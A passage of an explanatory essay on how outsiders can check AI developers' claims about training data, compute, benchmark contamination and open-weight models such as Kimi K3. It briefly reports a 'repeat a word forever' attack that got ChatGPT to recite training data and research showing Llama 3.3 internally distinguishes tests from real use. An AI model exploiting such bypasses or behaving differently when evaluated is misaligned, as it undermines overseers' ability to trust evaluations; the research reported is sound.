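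An appeals court heard xAI's challenge to that decision on November 18 and had not ruled ten days later (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*). At the hearing, one judge asked the state's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The case matters to people checking developers' claims mainly because it may settle how much detail California can demand. Meanwhile, xAI has published a summary that also names only broad groups of sources.

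### What a trained model can confirm

Shen and colleagues sort data transparency into five levels, according to what the developer discloses. They also consider how far someone with access only to the finished model could check each kind of disclosure.

| Level | What the developer provides | What the model alone can confirm |
|---|---|---|
| 1a. Dataset information | Size, sources, processing; whether the data include personal or copyrighted material | Very little, though the model may reveal a striking omission |
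| 1b. Supply chain | How the developer got the data, under what license or consent, and what it paid workers | Almost nothing |
| 2a. Membership access | A yes-or-no answer on whether a given document was in the data | Sometimes a "yes"; never a "no" |
| 2b. Subset access | Samples or parts of the data | Some evidence that the developer used them |
| 2c. Full access | All the data for one or more stages of training | Some evidence of use, but not that the data are complete |

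Most of what the two laws require belongs to levels 1a and 1b, where examining the model helps least. Filtering of training data, for example, is very hard to check. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, a research and advocacy group, argues in *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* that removing certain material from training data is probably the best safeguard against models helping with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. But a model that won't answer a question about nerve agents may never have seen the relevant papers, or may have learned from them and been taught to refuse.

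Even at level 2c, the checker still doesn't know whether the developer used the data it disclosed or whether it also used other data. Comparing the probability the model assigns to the disclosed text with the probability it assigns to similar unused text provides evidence of whether the disclosed data was used. Detecting undisclosed data is much harder because the checker doesn't know what text to look for.

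Shen and colleagues use these levels to explain why disclosure laws often disappoint. They describe three fallacies, each a gap between a law's stated aims and its effects.

The specification gap is the difference between a law's purpose and the information it requires. A person who wants to know whether a model was trained on her medical blog needs level 2a information, which neither law requires. Under AB 2013, she would learn only whether the data included some kind of personal information.

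A law can require companies to disclose their training data without anyone being able to make them do so accurately. US regulators have struggled to enforce accuracy even in nutrition labels, to which supporters often compare data disclosure. When the Food and Drug Administration sampled products in 1994, it found that 48% misstated their vitamin A and C content, and it later gave up random checks. Vitamins are also easier to measure than the contents of a training set. AB 2013 names no agency to enforce it, and a developer that discloses fully may give evidence to people who want to sue it over copyright. If the penalty for a vague summary is smaller than the likely cost of those lawsuits, the developer has a financial reason to be vague.

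The impact gap is the failure of accurate information to change what companies do. Customers can't switch to a model with better data practices if every capable model was trained on most of the internet. Shen and colleagues think disclosures should mainly serve journalists, academics and nonprofit groups, who can interpret them for everyone else. Those groups will still need ways to test the disclosures.

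### Membership inference

Membership inference means guessing from a model's behavior whether a particular text was in its training set. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training on a text usually makes the model assign slightly higher probabilities to the tokens in that text, so the tester measures those probabilities.

The basic statistic is the average log-probability of the text's tokens:

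L(d) = (1/n) × [log p(token 1) + log p(token 2) + … + log p(token n)]

Each probability takes account of the tokens before it. A higher L means a less surprising text, but that could be because the text is simple or formulaic. A better statistic subtracts the score that a second model, which never saw the text, gives it:

score = L(d) under the model being tested − L(d) under the reference model

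The tester also scores texts known not to be in the training set and sets a threshold that only 1% of them exceed. A text that scores above the threshold counts as a positive.

Most outsiders lack a good reference model, and many also lack a reliable set of texts the model wasn't trained on. Testers often compare documents from before the model's data cutoff with later ones, but these differ in subject and style as well as in whether the model saw them. Banaei and colleagues, whose experiment is described below, cite earlier work in which simple classifiers beat the best reported methods on such datasets without using the model at all. *Beyond Data Privacy* (2025), a survey of privacy risks, reports that under stricter conditions, existing methods did no better than random guessing on pre-training data. It attributes this to the size and variety of the data and to developers typically using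 each item only once. The methods work better on fine-tuning data, the smaller sets that developers use to adapt a model afterward.

#### An experiment with a known answer

Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, tested membership inference on a model whose exact training data they knew. They used OLMo 2 1B, a small open model with about a billion parameters, for which the Allen Institute for AI (AI2) had published the data and training recipe. They took a checkpoint, a copy of the model saved partway through training, and repeated the next 50 billion tokens of training in the original order, replacing 0.135% of those tokens with their own documents.

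These documents formed 7,814 pairs. The two documents in each pair were similar in source, length and difficulty, and a coin flip decided which one went into the training data. AI2's run, which had none of these insertions, served as the reference. The main results cover 4,832 pairs of previously unseen documents in which the inserted document appeared once in the training data.

On average, inserting a document raised the probability the model gave each of that document's tokens by about 2.2%, after subtracting the change for the document paired with it. The inserted document had the larger gain in 85.4% of pairs. But this small shift was hard to detect in any single document. At a 1% false-positive rate, the test caught only 3.8% of the inserted documents.

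Suppose a tester thinks a document has a 50% chance of being in the training data. At those rates, a positive result would raise the probability to 79%. A negative result would lower it only to 49.3%, because the test misses 96% of the documents that are in the data. If the tester instead screens 100,000 documents, of which 200 are in the data, the test will correctly flag about eight and wrongly flag about 1,000.

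These figures also depend on a reference model that no ordinary outsider could have. Weaker references gave weaker results:

| Reference model | Who could have it | How often an inserted document outscored an unused one |
|---|---|---|
| None | Anyone who can see token probabilities | At most 56.6% |
| Checkpoint from before the final stage | Anyone, if the developer released it | 60.3% |
| Same recipe and data in a different order | Someone with the recipe and the data | 74.5% |
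| Identical run without the inserted documents | Nobody outside an experiment | 76.7% |

Guessing would score 50%. For a closed model, the tester has at best the access described in the first row, and often less, because many paid interfaces don't return the necessary probabilities.

The test catches more documents when they are repeated in the training data. It caught 6% of scientific papers that appeared once, 14% of those that appeared twice, 41% of those that appeared four times and 79% of those that appeared eight times, though each of the last three figures comes from only about 100 pairs. It also did much better on short question-and-answer posts when the researchers set a separate threshold for them, catching 52%. So the method has some chance of catching a widely copied article but will usually miss a long document that appeared once. The traces also fade during training, and documents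 that went in near the start of the stage had lost at least 79% of their initial effect by its end.

The experiment used one small model, and larger models tend to memorize more, so the exact rates may not carry over. But other parts of the setup made detection easier than usual. The documents came in the last stage before the model's final tuning, each at the start of a block of text, and most outsiders wouldn't have such well-matched texts for comparison.

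#### Testing a whole collection

A publisher usually wants to know whether a model was trained on its archive, not on a single article. Small shifts add up over many documents. Banaei and colleagues found that 13 matched pairs gave an 80% chance of detecting training at the usual 5% significance level. They needed 14 pairs with the reference retrained in a different order, and 87 with the earlier checkpoint.

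This is the most promising result for outsiders, but it depends on how closely the comparison text matches the text being tested. The model also assigned higher probability to scientific papers that the researchers had not inserted, because it had trained on similar papers. That shift was almost twice as large as the effect of inserting a paper. A publisher that compared its archive with unrelated text could therefore find a highly significant difference even if the model had never trained on its articles. A larger sample would only measure the same bias more precisely.

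The publisher can avoid this problem by planning ahead. It generates 100 random strings, picks one by lottery to hide in its web pages, and keeps the other 99 secret. If a model wasn't trained on the hidden string, known as a canary, there is only a 1% chance that it will assign that string a higher probability than all the others. The publisher doesn't have to guess what unused articles would look like, but the developer may remove the canary when cleaning the data, and a string that the model sees only once may have too small an effect to detect. Shen and colleagues list making canaries survive as an open research problem. The method also doesn't work for material published before anyone thought to add a canary.

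### Memorized passages

A more direct test is to give the model the start of a passage and see whether it continues it word for word. Testers usually report the share of passages for which the model, given 50 tokens, reproduces the next 50 exactly. A tester with access to the token probabilities doesn't need to generate any text, because multiplying the probabilities of the 50 correct tokens gives the chance that the model would produce them all.

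A long exact match is strong evidence that a model was trained on the text if the passage is distinctive, because luck is not a plausible explanation. Even a model that gave every correct token a 50% chance would reproduce a 50-token passage less than once in a hundred trillion attempts. In 2025 Cooper and colleagues tested open models and found that Llama 3.1 70B had memorized about 42% of the first Harry Potter book well enough to reproduce 50-token passages at least half the time.

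Identifying where the model got the text is harder. Popular books appear in quotations, reviews and unauthorized copies all over the web, so a match doesn't show whether the developer obtained the book itself, or where it came from. Legal notices and famous speeches are poor test material for the same reason. Shen and colleagues also cite a 2025 study in which models completed passages verbatim that were missing from their training data, by the usual measure of overlapping runs of words. The models had pieced the text together from fragments and variants. Depending on what the developer's claim means, such a match could be a false alarm or show that a definition of "not in the training data" is too narrow.

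Failing to extract a passage from a model is weak evidence that the passage was not in its training data, because models can learn from text without being able to reproduce it. Developers also train chatbots not to recite training data and may filter their answers. In 2023 Nasr and colleagues got around this training by asking ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever. It eventually began reciting training data, and about $200 worth of queries yielded more than 10,000 distinct passages. A tester using only ordinary requests would have concluded that the chatbot had memorized far less.

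### The order of a benchmark's questions

The third test, which Oren and colleagues proposed in 2023, looks for a benchmark's questions in the training data, which would make a high score hard to interpret. The order of questions in a benchmark file is often arbitrary. A model trained on the file may have learned which question follows which, and so may assign the published order a higher probability than a shuffled one. There is no reason to expect this from a model that wasn't trained on the file.

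1. Feed the model the questions in their published order and add up the log-probabilities of all the tokens.
2. Shuffle the questions and do the same again, 99 times.
3. Count the shuffled versions that score at least as high as the published one. Add one to that count and divide by 100 to get the p-value, the probability of a result at least this extreme if the model had no preference for the published order.

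If the published order ranks above all 99 shuffles, the p-value is 0.01. A tester who chose a 5% threshold in advance would count this as a positive result. Most benchmarks are too long for a model to process at once, so the tester splits the file into sections, compares the published order with the average of several shuffles in each section, and combines the results.

Unlike membership inference, this test doesn't need a reference model or a set of unused texts, because it compares the file with shuffled copies of itself. The p-value is valid only if the published order is arbitrary. If the questions are sorted by subject or difficulty, even an uncontaminated model might assign the published order a higher probability, since each question would make the next one more predictable. Testers should check the file for sorting before they run the test.

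Oren and colleagues could detect test sets of 1,000 questions that had appeared only a few times in training. They found little sign of widespread contamination in five public models. But a developer's software may shuffle the questions before training or split them into separate documents, which destroys the order the test relies on, though the model can still learn the answers. The training data may also include the questions in paraphrase or from a discussion forum. Many current benchmarks, such as GPQA Diamond, are also short, which makes contamination much harder to detect with this test.

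A positive result shows that the file was probably in the training data, but not how much it raised the score. To estimate that, a tester needs new questions of the same difficulty, such as Epoch AI's 50 held-back FrontierMath problems. A lower score on new questions matters whatever the cause, and testers can measure it even on closed models that don't reveal token probabilities.

### Checking a computing-power figure

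A developer's figures for computing power have to agree with the other figures it publishes. The standard estimate of the arithmetic in a training run is:

operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens

For each token, every active parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes its prediction, and about four more when the training software works out how to adjust the parameters. "Active" matters for models that use only some of their parameters at a time. DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for any one token. According to its technical report, DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

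6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

The same report puts pre-training, the main stage, at 2.664 million hours of work by Nvidia H800 chips. At 16-bit precision, an H800 can do at most about 989 trillion operations a second. If every chip had run at that speed throughout, the total would have been:

2.664 million hours × 3,600 seconds × (989 × 10¹²) ≈ 9.5 × 10²⁴ operations

Dividing the first total by the second gives about 35%. Chips in a large training run never reach their peak, because they spend time moving data and waiting for each other. Meta reported 38% to 43% for its largest Llama 3 model, so 35% is believable. DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic at 8-bit precision, where the chip's peak is about twice the one used here, so the 35% is useful for comparing training runs but doesn't measure how busy the chips were.

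The check can expose an impossible claim but not a moderately false one. If DeepSeek had reported 300,000 chip-hours, the chips would have had to run at about one and a half times even their 8-bit peak. But if anything from 20% to 50% of the 16-bit peak counts as plausible, any figure from about 1.8 million to 4.6 million chip-hours would have passed.

The match shows only that DeepSeek's figures are consistent with each other. As with Llama 3.1, outsiders can confirm the parameter count but must rely on the company for the token count and chip hours. A developer could invent a training run by doing the same multiplication and choosing numbers that agree.

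The figures may also be accurate but cover less than readers assume. DeepSeek added the GPU hours for later training stages and assumed a rental price of $2 an hour to get a total of $5.576 million. News coverage in early 2025 often treated this as the cost of developing the model, but DeepSeek's report states that it excludes earlier research and experiments. It also excludes the cost of buying the chips and paying the staff. Readers can't calculate those costs from the final run, because its parameter and token counts don't reflect failed experiments.

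### Proving facts about secret data

The outside tests are weak mainly because the developer holds the evidence. The developer could let others verify particular facts without publishing the data. Cryptographers and AI researchers have proposed several ways to do this, but none is routine for large models.

#### Committing to the data and replaying the training

A developer can commit itself to a file without revealing what is in it by publishing the file's cryptographic hash, a short string that a computer calculates from the file. Changing one character of the file changes the hash completely, and nobody can feasibly construct a different file with the same hash.

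1. Before training, the developer publishes a hash of the training data, the code, the order of the data and the random starting parameters.
2. During training, it saves checkpoints at regular intervals and publishes a hash of each.
3. After training, a verifier picks some of the segments between checkpoints at random.
4. For each one, the developer gives the verifier the first checkpoint and the data for that segment, under confidentiality.
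5. The verifier checks these files against the published hashes, runs the segment again, and compares the result with the next checkpoint.

If the two match closely, the developer very probably used only the committed data for that segment. This is a big advantage over the outside tests, which cannot show that a disclosure is complete. The verifier can also search the committed data for a benchmark's questions or a publisher's articles.

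The cost depends on how much of the training the verifier repeats. Repeating 1% of DeepSeek-V3's pre-training would take about 27,000 chip hours, or roughly $53,000 at DeepSeek's assumed price per chip hour. The developer would also have to store many checkpoints of several terabytes each. Both expenses are small compared with the cost of training, but the verifier needs a suitable cluster of chips and staff who can run it.

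Sampling will probably catch a large fraud but miss a small one. Suppose the run has 1,000 segments and the verifier replays ten at random. If the developer secretly used other data in 100 segments, the verifier has about a 65% chance of picking at least one of them. If it cheated in only one segment, the chance is 1%. If DeepSeek-V3's training run were divided this way, each segment would hold almost 15 billion tokens, enough to fit a benchmark's questions and answers many thousands of times over.

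The comparison in the last step is also inexact. The same training code can give slightly different results on different chips, or even when run twice on the same chips, so the verifier has to accept a near match. A dishonest developer can exploit that tolerance by constructing a false series of checkpoints that looks close enough but takes less computing power than real training. *Proof-of-Learning Is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang et al., 2023) describes such attacks. The developer could also train the model further after the last checkpoint, so the verifier needs to confirm that the final hash matches the model that customers use.

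A zero-knowledge proof shows mathematically that a calculation was done correctly and reveals nothing else about the inputs, so the verifier would not need to see any data. Researchers have produced such proofs for training, but one 2024 system took many minutes to prove a single training step for an image model with ten million parameters. DeepSeek-V3 is more than 60,000 times that size and needed many thousands of steps.

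#### Running an agreed test on attested hardware

Some processors can run a program in an area of memory that the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter. The processor calculates a hash of the program and signs the hash with a key that the manufacturer built in. This signed statement, called an attestation, lets outsiders confirm which program ran.

A developer and a critic could agree on a program that counts how many of a benchmark's questions appear in the training data. The developer loads the data into the sealed area. The program checks that the data match the hash published before training, counts the questions and releases only the total, so the critic never sees the data. The developer can't change the result. The processor does ordinary arithmetic at close to its normal speed, so this takes far less computing time than a zero-knowledge proof.

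The security depends on the chip and its manufacturer. Researchers have repeatedly extracted secrets from sealed areas by observing side effects such as timing. In 2025, several groups defeated the protection on widely used server processors with inexpensive devices placed between the processor and its memory. Such attacks require physical access to the machine. This is a small risk for a bank that rents a server from a cloud company, but a developer whose claims are being checked may own the building where the machine is kept. Putting the machine in a neutral data center would help.

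The attestation also covers only what the developer loaded. *Make Powerful Machines Verifiable*, an essay in favor of such technology, warns that the party being examined can cherry-pick the data it provides or include decoys. It concludes that a verifier must also know where the AI hardware is and where the secret data come from. Otherwise, a developer could pass every test on one dataset while training its real model on another in a different building. Combining attestation with replayed training would partly close this gap by tying the dataset to a particular model.

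### Whether verification can backfire

Some critics think these techniques could make accountability worse. In *Don't Trust the Process*, Paris, Moon and Guo (2026) accept that developers have reasons to exaggerate and that secrecy makes exaggeration easier. But they criticize the assumptions researchers make when they turn a complicated question about governance into something a computer can verify. They argue that existing approaches share systematic fallacies, which leave loopholes for dishonest developers and lead people to trust the results too much.

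A valid proof that a benchmark wasn't in the training data could still mislead the public. The proof needs a definition of overlap, such as any run of 13 words that appears in both. A developer could have a language model paraphrase every question, train on the paraphrases, and still prove zero overlap under that definition. The public would hear that cryptography had confirmed the benchmark was clean, and careful readers who would otherwise have been suspicious of the score might trust it.

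Shen and colleagues are much more favorable to technical verification but describe the same weakness. Two versions of a sentence that differ only by a comma have unrelated hashes, so they suspect that cryptographic methods may suit mainly the parts of a disclosure that have one exact form, such as training dates. For everything else, they want better definitions of what it means for a text to be in a training set.

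A defender of verification could reply that the paraphrasing developer would have made the same claim without a proof, and more easily. With a proof, the developer has to commit to a definition that critics can attack. Getting around the proof also takes effort and leaves records and witnesses. On this view, the remedy is a stricter test and a more modest announcement, such as "no run of 13 words from this benchmark appears in the data with this hash".

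This reply works if the people who rely on the proof read the definition. Most customers, journalists and legislators won't, so Paris and colleagues have the stronger argument in those cases. The danger is greatest when a regulator accepts a proof in place of other evidence, because the developer then has to satisfy only the program.

Paris and colleagues want the field to develop non-technical verification alongside technical methods. Some claims about training data can only be checked non-technically. A hash can show whether the text of a license agreement or payroll file has changed, but not whether the people named in it gave their consent or received the money. For claims like these, Shen and colleagues expect that checking may have to start with complaints from data workers, vendors and consumers who know that a disclosure is wrong.

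## What open weights let an outsider check

Most outside tests of training data work better on a model with public weights, because many paid interfaces hide the token probabilities that those tests need. Open weights also allow checks that no customer of a closed model can make. In a typical release, the developer publishes the trained parameters, a configuration file that describes how they fit together, and enough code to run the model. It usually withholds the training data and training code.

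### What a downloaded model allows

#### A version that stays the same

A developer can change or withdraw a closed model while people are still studying it. *Rethinking open source generative AI* (Liesenfeld and Dingemanse, 2024) reports that many research teams relied on OpenAI's davinci models until the company retired them, which made a lot of published work hard to reproduce. A downloaded copy of an open model doesn't change. If a tester publishes the file's hash, anyone whose copy gives the same hash can be confident of having the same model. A matching name isn't enough, because developers sometimes upload corrected files under an old name.

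#### Size and architecture

A model's weights are numbers arranged in tables, so an outsider can find the parameter count by adding up the entries in each table. A table with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns contributes about 16.8 million. *Kimi K3*, the model card for an open-weight model that Beijing-based Moonshot AI released in July 2026, gives a total of 2.8 trillion. A reader can roughly check that total from the size of the files alone. Forkast reported that they take up 1.4 terabytes, which is what 2.8 trillion parameters would need at four bits (half a byte) each.

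Many developers of closed models don't disclose even these basic facts. In Wan and colleagues' 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, the five developers with open flagship models earned 75% to 100% of the points for information about the model itself, while six of the eight with closed models earned none.

The published files show a model's specifications but not how well it works. For example, Moonshot says that K3 can take in a million tokens at once. An outsider can confirm that limit in the configuration file, but only a test can show whether K3 uses that much text well.

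#### Tests without permission

Anyone with the weights and suitable computers can run the model as often as they like, on any questions, and the developer can't revoke their access. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the US government, found that an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2 Thinking, was highly censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic. Having the weights helps test for censorship because a developer's website may also filter answers, and a tester who uses only the website can't tell whether the model or the filter caused a refusal.

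Anzen Research (2026), a little-known group, tested the safety of Kimi K3, published the logs and invited Moonshot to reply. Because the weights are open, a reader who doubts one of the group's figures can run the same test on the same weights.

#### Internal activity

As a language model processes text, it turns each token into long lists of numbers called activations. Customers of a closed model see only the output, while someone with the weights can record the activations and look for patterns. This helps determine whether a model can distinguish a test from real use, which is hard to judge from behavior alone.

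For *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025), Nguyen and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the activations of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. The classifier could separate test prompts from prompts typical of real use, and it also labeled existing safety evaluations as tests. The model therefore had information that would let it behave differently during a test. The experiment doesn't establish that the model used this information, and the classifier may have picked up on superficial differences in wording.

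#### Further training

Developers often describe a model's safeguards without showing how easily someone could undo them. Researchers with the weights can measure this by training a copy of the model on material related to the ability the safeguard is meant to suppress, and seeing how quickly that ability returns.

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues trained their own small models, each with 6.9 billion parameters, after filtering text related to biological threats out of some models' training data. The filtered models withstood up to 300 million tokens of further training on such text, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added afterward. The filtered models could still use dangerous information if somebody put it in the prompt.

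Some models have weak safeguards. CAISI reported that when British and American government testers gave Kimi K3 offensive hacking tasks in July 2026, its safeguards did not stop it from attempting them.

#### Where a model came from

A developer may say that it trained a model from scratch when it started from somebody else's. If both models' weights are public, outsiders can check this claim by comparing them. Training starts from random numbers, so the weights of two separately trained models are almost uncorrelated, even if the models behave alike. Two independent tables of 16.8 million numbers typically have a correlation of about 0.0002 (one divided by the square root of 16.8 million). The weights of a model made by lightly retraining another usually have a correlation close to 1 with the original's.

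Developers can disguise a copied model by rearranging its parts, so researchers have designed tests that still work after such changes. In *Independence Tests for Language Models*, Zhu and colleagues (2025) compared all 210 pairs of 21 open models and correctly identified every pair with a shared origin.

Public disputes often rest on weaker evidence. In July 2025 an anonymous group called HonestAGI argued that Huawei had built its Pangu Pro model from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, and Huawei denied it. The group had found a correlation of 0.927 between summary statistics for each layer of the two models. That comparison involves only a few dozen values, and models with similar designs might show the same pattern without sharing any weights.

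The method fails if either model is closed. Fortune (2026) reported that the coding company Cursor used a Kimi model to help build its agent Composer 2, but outsiders can't measure how much of Kimi remains in it without Composer 2's weights. Comparing weights also doesn't detect distillation, in which a developer trains its model on another model's answers, because distillation copies behavior, not weights. Forkast reported that a White House official, Michael Kratsios, had accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model on a large scale. Outsiders can't settle that accusation by downloading Kimi K3.

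### When another company runs the model

The largest open models are too big for most outsiders to run. QuantTrio's *Kimi-K3-Cubic-2.5Bit* is a compressed copy of Kimi K3 that stores most of its parameters at about 2.5 bits each. It takes up roughly 875 gigabytes and still needs a server with eight of Nvidia's H200 chips, which together hold about 1,130 gigabytes. The original doesn't fit on that server. Because compression slightly changes the model, a low score from the copy is weak evidence against the developer's reported score.

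Most people therefore pay a host, a company that runs open models on its own servers. The served model, the version customers reach, may perform worse than the published one. In August 2025 Artificial Analysis tested OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b on a range of hosts, using the "high" effort setting and the 30-question 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination. Willison (2025), in *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers*, recorded the first results and an update a few days later. Each score is the median of 32 runs.

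| Host | First result | By August 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Cerebras, Nebius, Fireworks, Deepinfra, Novita, Together.ai | 93.3% | 93.3% |
| Parasail | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| Groq | 86.7% | 93.3% |
| Amazon | 83.3% | 80.0% |
| Microsoft Azure | 80.0% | 93.3% |
| CompactifAI | 36.7% | not listed |
| Google Vertex | not listed | 83.3% |

One question is worth 3.3 points, and with 32 runs, chance would rarely move a median by more than that. The small drop in Amazon's score may be due to chance, but Azure's first result was four questions below the leaders. A Microsoft employee explained that Azure had been running old software that ignored the effort setting, so customers who asked for high effort got medium. CompactifAI sells compressed models that it had advertised as retaining the original's accuracy, and its score is strong evidence that this compressed model didn't.

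Epoch AI later ran several open models on GPQA Diamond through different hosts, four times each, and found differences between hosts for every model. Some hosts returned empty answers or cut answers off before the advertised limit. When Epoch reached Amazon's service through the reseller OpenRouter, gpt-oss performed the same at all three effort levels because the setting didn't get through. Epoch counted failed requests as wrong answers, so part of the gap reflects unreliable service and would shrink if the tester kept retrying. Hosts had more trouble with the newer GLM-4.6 than with the established Qwen3, which is a problem for checkers because they usually want to test a model soon after its release.

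Scores are a slow way to find such problems. Gao, Liang and Guestrin proposed a more direct check in *Model Equality Testing* (2024). The tester sends the same prompts many times to the host and to a trusted copy of the weights, then uses a statistical test to judge whether the two sets of answers could have come from the same model. Of 31 services that hosted Meta's Llama models, 11 gave answers that differed measurably from those of the published weights. The test doesn't show why the answers differed, and some of the differences may have been too small to matter to customers.

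Someone who gets a surprisingly low score from one host should try another before blaming the developer. OpenAI now supplies a test that hosts of gpt-oss can use to check their setup. The developer's own service can also act as a reference, but relying on it means trusting the company under review. If the services disagree, someone with enough hardware can find out which is wrong by running the published weights, an option outsiders don't have with a closed model.

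### What the weights leave unknown

A tester who downloads a model gets only the result of its training. Membership inference can sometimes show that a particular text was in the training data, but it can't produce a list of sources. The tester also can't learn from the weights how many tokens the developer used, what it paid the people who prepared the data, or how many training runs failed.

Open weights also don't reveal the tests a developer ran before release. A checker can measure what the finished model does but can't find out whether staff noticed a problem before releasing it. The weights of one version also don't provide reliable information about the versions the developer rejected.

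In April 2025 Meta advertised a high ranking for Llama 4 Maverick on LMArena, a site where people vote on anonymous models' answers. An "experimental" version had earned that ranking, and the version Meta released placed far lower. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) later found that Meta had tested 27 private versions on the site before the launch. Picking the best of 27 equally good versions would by itself inflate the score by about two standard errors on average. Outsiders could test the released model and discover that it was weaker than advertised, but they couldn't examine the versions Meta didn't release.

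Open weights can make it harder to study how people use a model after its release. People who download the model can run it on their own machines, where the developer can't see what they do. In the 2025 transparency index, open developers earned an average of 20% of the points for usage data, compared with 28% for closed developers. Those figures cover few companies, but the difference is in the expected direction.

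### Moonshot's hacking score

A safety claim that Moonshot made in October 2026 shows how much an outsider can check by downloading a model. Moonshot said that it had removed material related to cyberattacks from the training of its improved model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, before the open release. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a version without these cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks in Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, while the released version solved 81%. The older Kimi K3 had solved 33.3%, and DeepSeek's rival open model, V4.1-Flash, had solved 85.7%.

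In *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, a commentary on the announcement, Maier (2026) explains that Moonshot removed security data at two stages of training but kept general coding tasks. Maier welcomes the comparison of the model with and without this safeguard as a rare one, which seems fair. The safeguard had a modest effect. It doubled the share of failed tasks, from 9.5% to 19%, but the released model was still far better at hacking than its predecessor.

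Outsiders who have the weights can test the model behind the 81% figure. They can replicate the finding with a different test, but they can't reproduce the exact score unless Moonshot shares its tasks. They can't measure the 90.5% figure without the unfiltered version. Training the released model on security data wouldn't recreate that version, because nobody outside Moonshot knows what the company removed. If the model doesn't know a subject, Moonshot might have removed it, or it might never have been in the data.

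Other claims in Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* are easier to check:

| Moonshot's claim | What someone with the weights can do |
|---|---|
| K3.1 Pro is a "3T-class" model | Count the parameters |
| It scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents | Re-run the test with the same scaffold and effort level |
| On an in-house test, false claims fell from 23.4% for K3 to 8.3% | Compare the two models on new questions, since both have open weights |
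| It scored 81% on the in-house hacking test | Test the same ability another way |
| It would have scored 90.5% without the data cuts | Nothing |

An outsider can also use the percentages to estimate how strong the evidence is. All four hacking scores fit a test of 21 tasks, with the models solving 19, 17, 7 and 18 of them. If each score is the share of tasks solved, the only other totals below 100 that fit are 42, 63 and 84. With 21 tasks, removing the data would have lowered the model's score by only two tasks, and chance could easily produce a gap that small. Even with 84 tasks, the gap would not quite be significant at the usual 5% level if the two versions' results were independent.

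Outside tests have since supported part of Moonshot's account. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested the model on simulated corporate networks and compared it with Mythos 5, an Anthropic model from June, in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (AISI, 2026). *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that Kimi completed the full attack on one network in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two of ten. Neither broke into the hardest network, although two newer OpenAI models had. These results fit Moonshot's statement that K3.1 Pro remains behind the best closed models, and they confirm that the released version is still capable of serious hacking. They don't show whether removing the data helped.

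O'Brien and colleagues avoided this problem by releasing both their filtered and unfiltered models, so anyone can measure the difference. They could do so because their models were small and fairly weak. If Moonshot published the unfiltered Kimi, it would give everyone the abilities it had tried to remove. It could instead let a few outside testers query that version privately, but the public would then have to rely on those testers.

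### Open developers in the transparency index

Releasing weights doesn't mean that a company is open about everything else. Wan and colleagues compared developers with open and closed flagship models, but their paper prints two different sets of averages for the groups of open developers. These averages come from the final company scores:

| Group | Scores | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights, more transparent | IBM 95, AI21 Labs 66 | 80.5 |
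| Open weights, less transparent | DeepSeek 32, Meta 31, Alibaba 26 | 29.7 |
| All open weights | The five above | 50.0 |
| Closed weights | Writer 72, Anthropic 46, Google 41, Amazon 39, OpenAI 35, Mistral 18, Midjourney 14, xAI 14 | 34.9 |

Open developers scored 15 points higher than closed ones on average, but IBM accounts for most of that gap. Without IBM, the open average falls to 38.8. The median open developer scored 32, slightly below the closed median of 37. With only 13 companies and such widely spread scores, a 15-point gap could easily be due to chance.

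Releasing the weights earns a developer only one of the 100 points. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta each disclosed the size of their training data, which earned them one of the five points for data properties. AI21 Labs earned none of the five. IBM was the only one of the 13 companies to release code that lets others train its model. Writer, whose model can't be downloaded, outscored four of the five open-weight developers.

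### The dispute over "open"

Developers often describe open-weight models as open source, and critics object that the term implies more than releasing the weights. For ordinary software, open source means that anyone may read, change and share the code that programmers wrote. A model's weights are more like the finished program, because rebuilding the model requires the training data and code.

Liesenfeld and Dingemanse call it open-washing when a company takes credit for openness but withholds the information that would expose it to scientific and legal scrutiny. They rate models as open, partial or closed on 14 dimensions. Six cover what the developer makes available, including data, code, license, and the weights before and after fine-tuning, while six cover documentation and two cover how people can get access. A developer that released only its weights under a good license could be fully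 open on just three of the 14. In a survey of 40 text models and six image models, they found that many models billed as open source were "'open weight' at best".

Some critics say that announcing a model in a blog post with a flattering score table and no proper technical documentation is little more than pseudoscience. That criticism goes too far when the weights are available and the tests are public, because readers can then re-run the tests themselves.

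The Open Source Initiative, a nonprofit that approves software licenses, also says that open weights alone don't make an AI system open source. Its definition, adopted in October 2024, requires the weights, the code for training and running the model, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Meta publicly disagreed with the definition. Some open source advocates thought it was too weak because it doesn't require developers to release data they can't legally share.

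Under the same definition, people must be free to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose without asking permission. TechInformed reported that the Kimi K3 license requires some companies that sell access to the model to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot, and large products to display its branding. Those conditions mean K3 isn't open source in this sense. They make little difference to someone checking Moonshot's claims, because they don't apply to internal use.

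Widder, Whittaker and West (2024) make a broader criticism in *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters*, published in *Nature*. They agree that openness can bring transparency and let people reuse and extend models. But they argue that it doesn't loosen a few large companies' hold over AI, because those companies still control most of the computing power, data and development tools. They also accuse companies of using the language of openness to influence regulation. Their argument is mainly about economic power, so it is a weaker objection to using open weights to check claims, though it still applies to checkers who can't afford a server with eight H200s.

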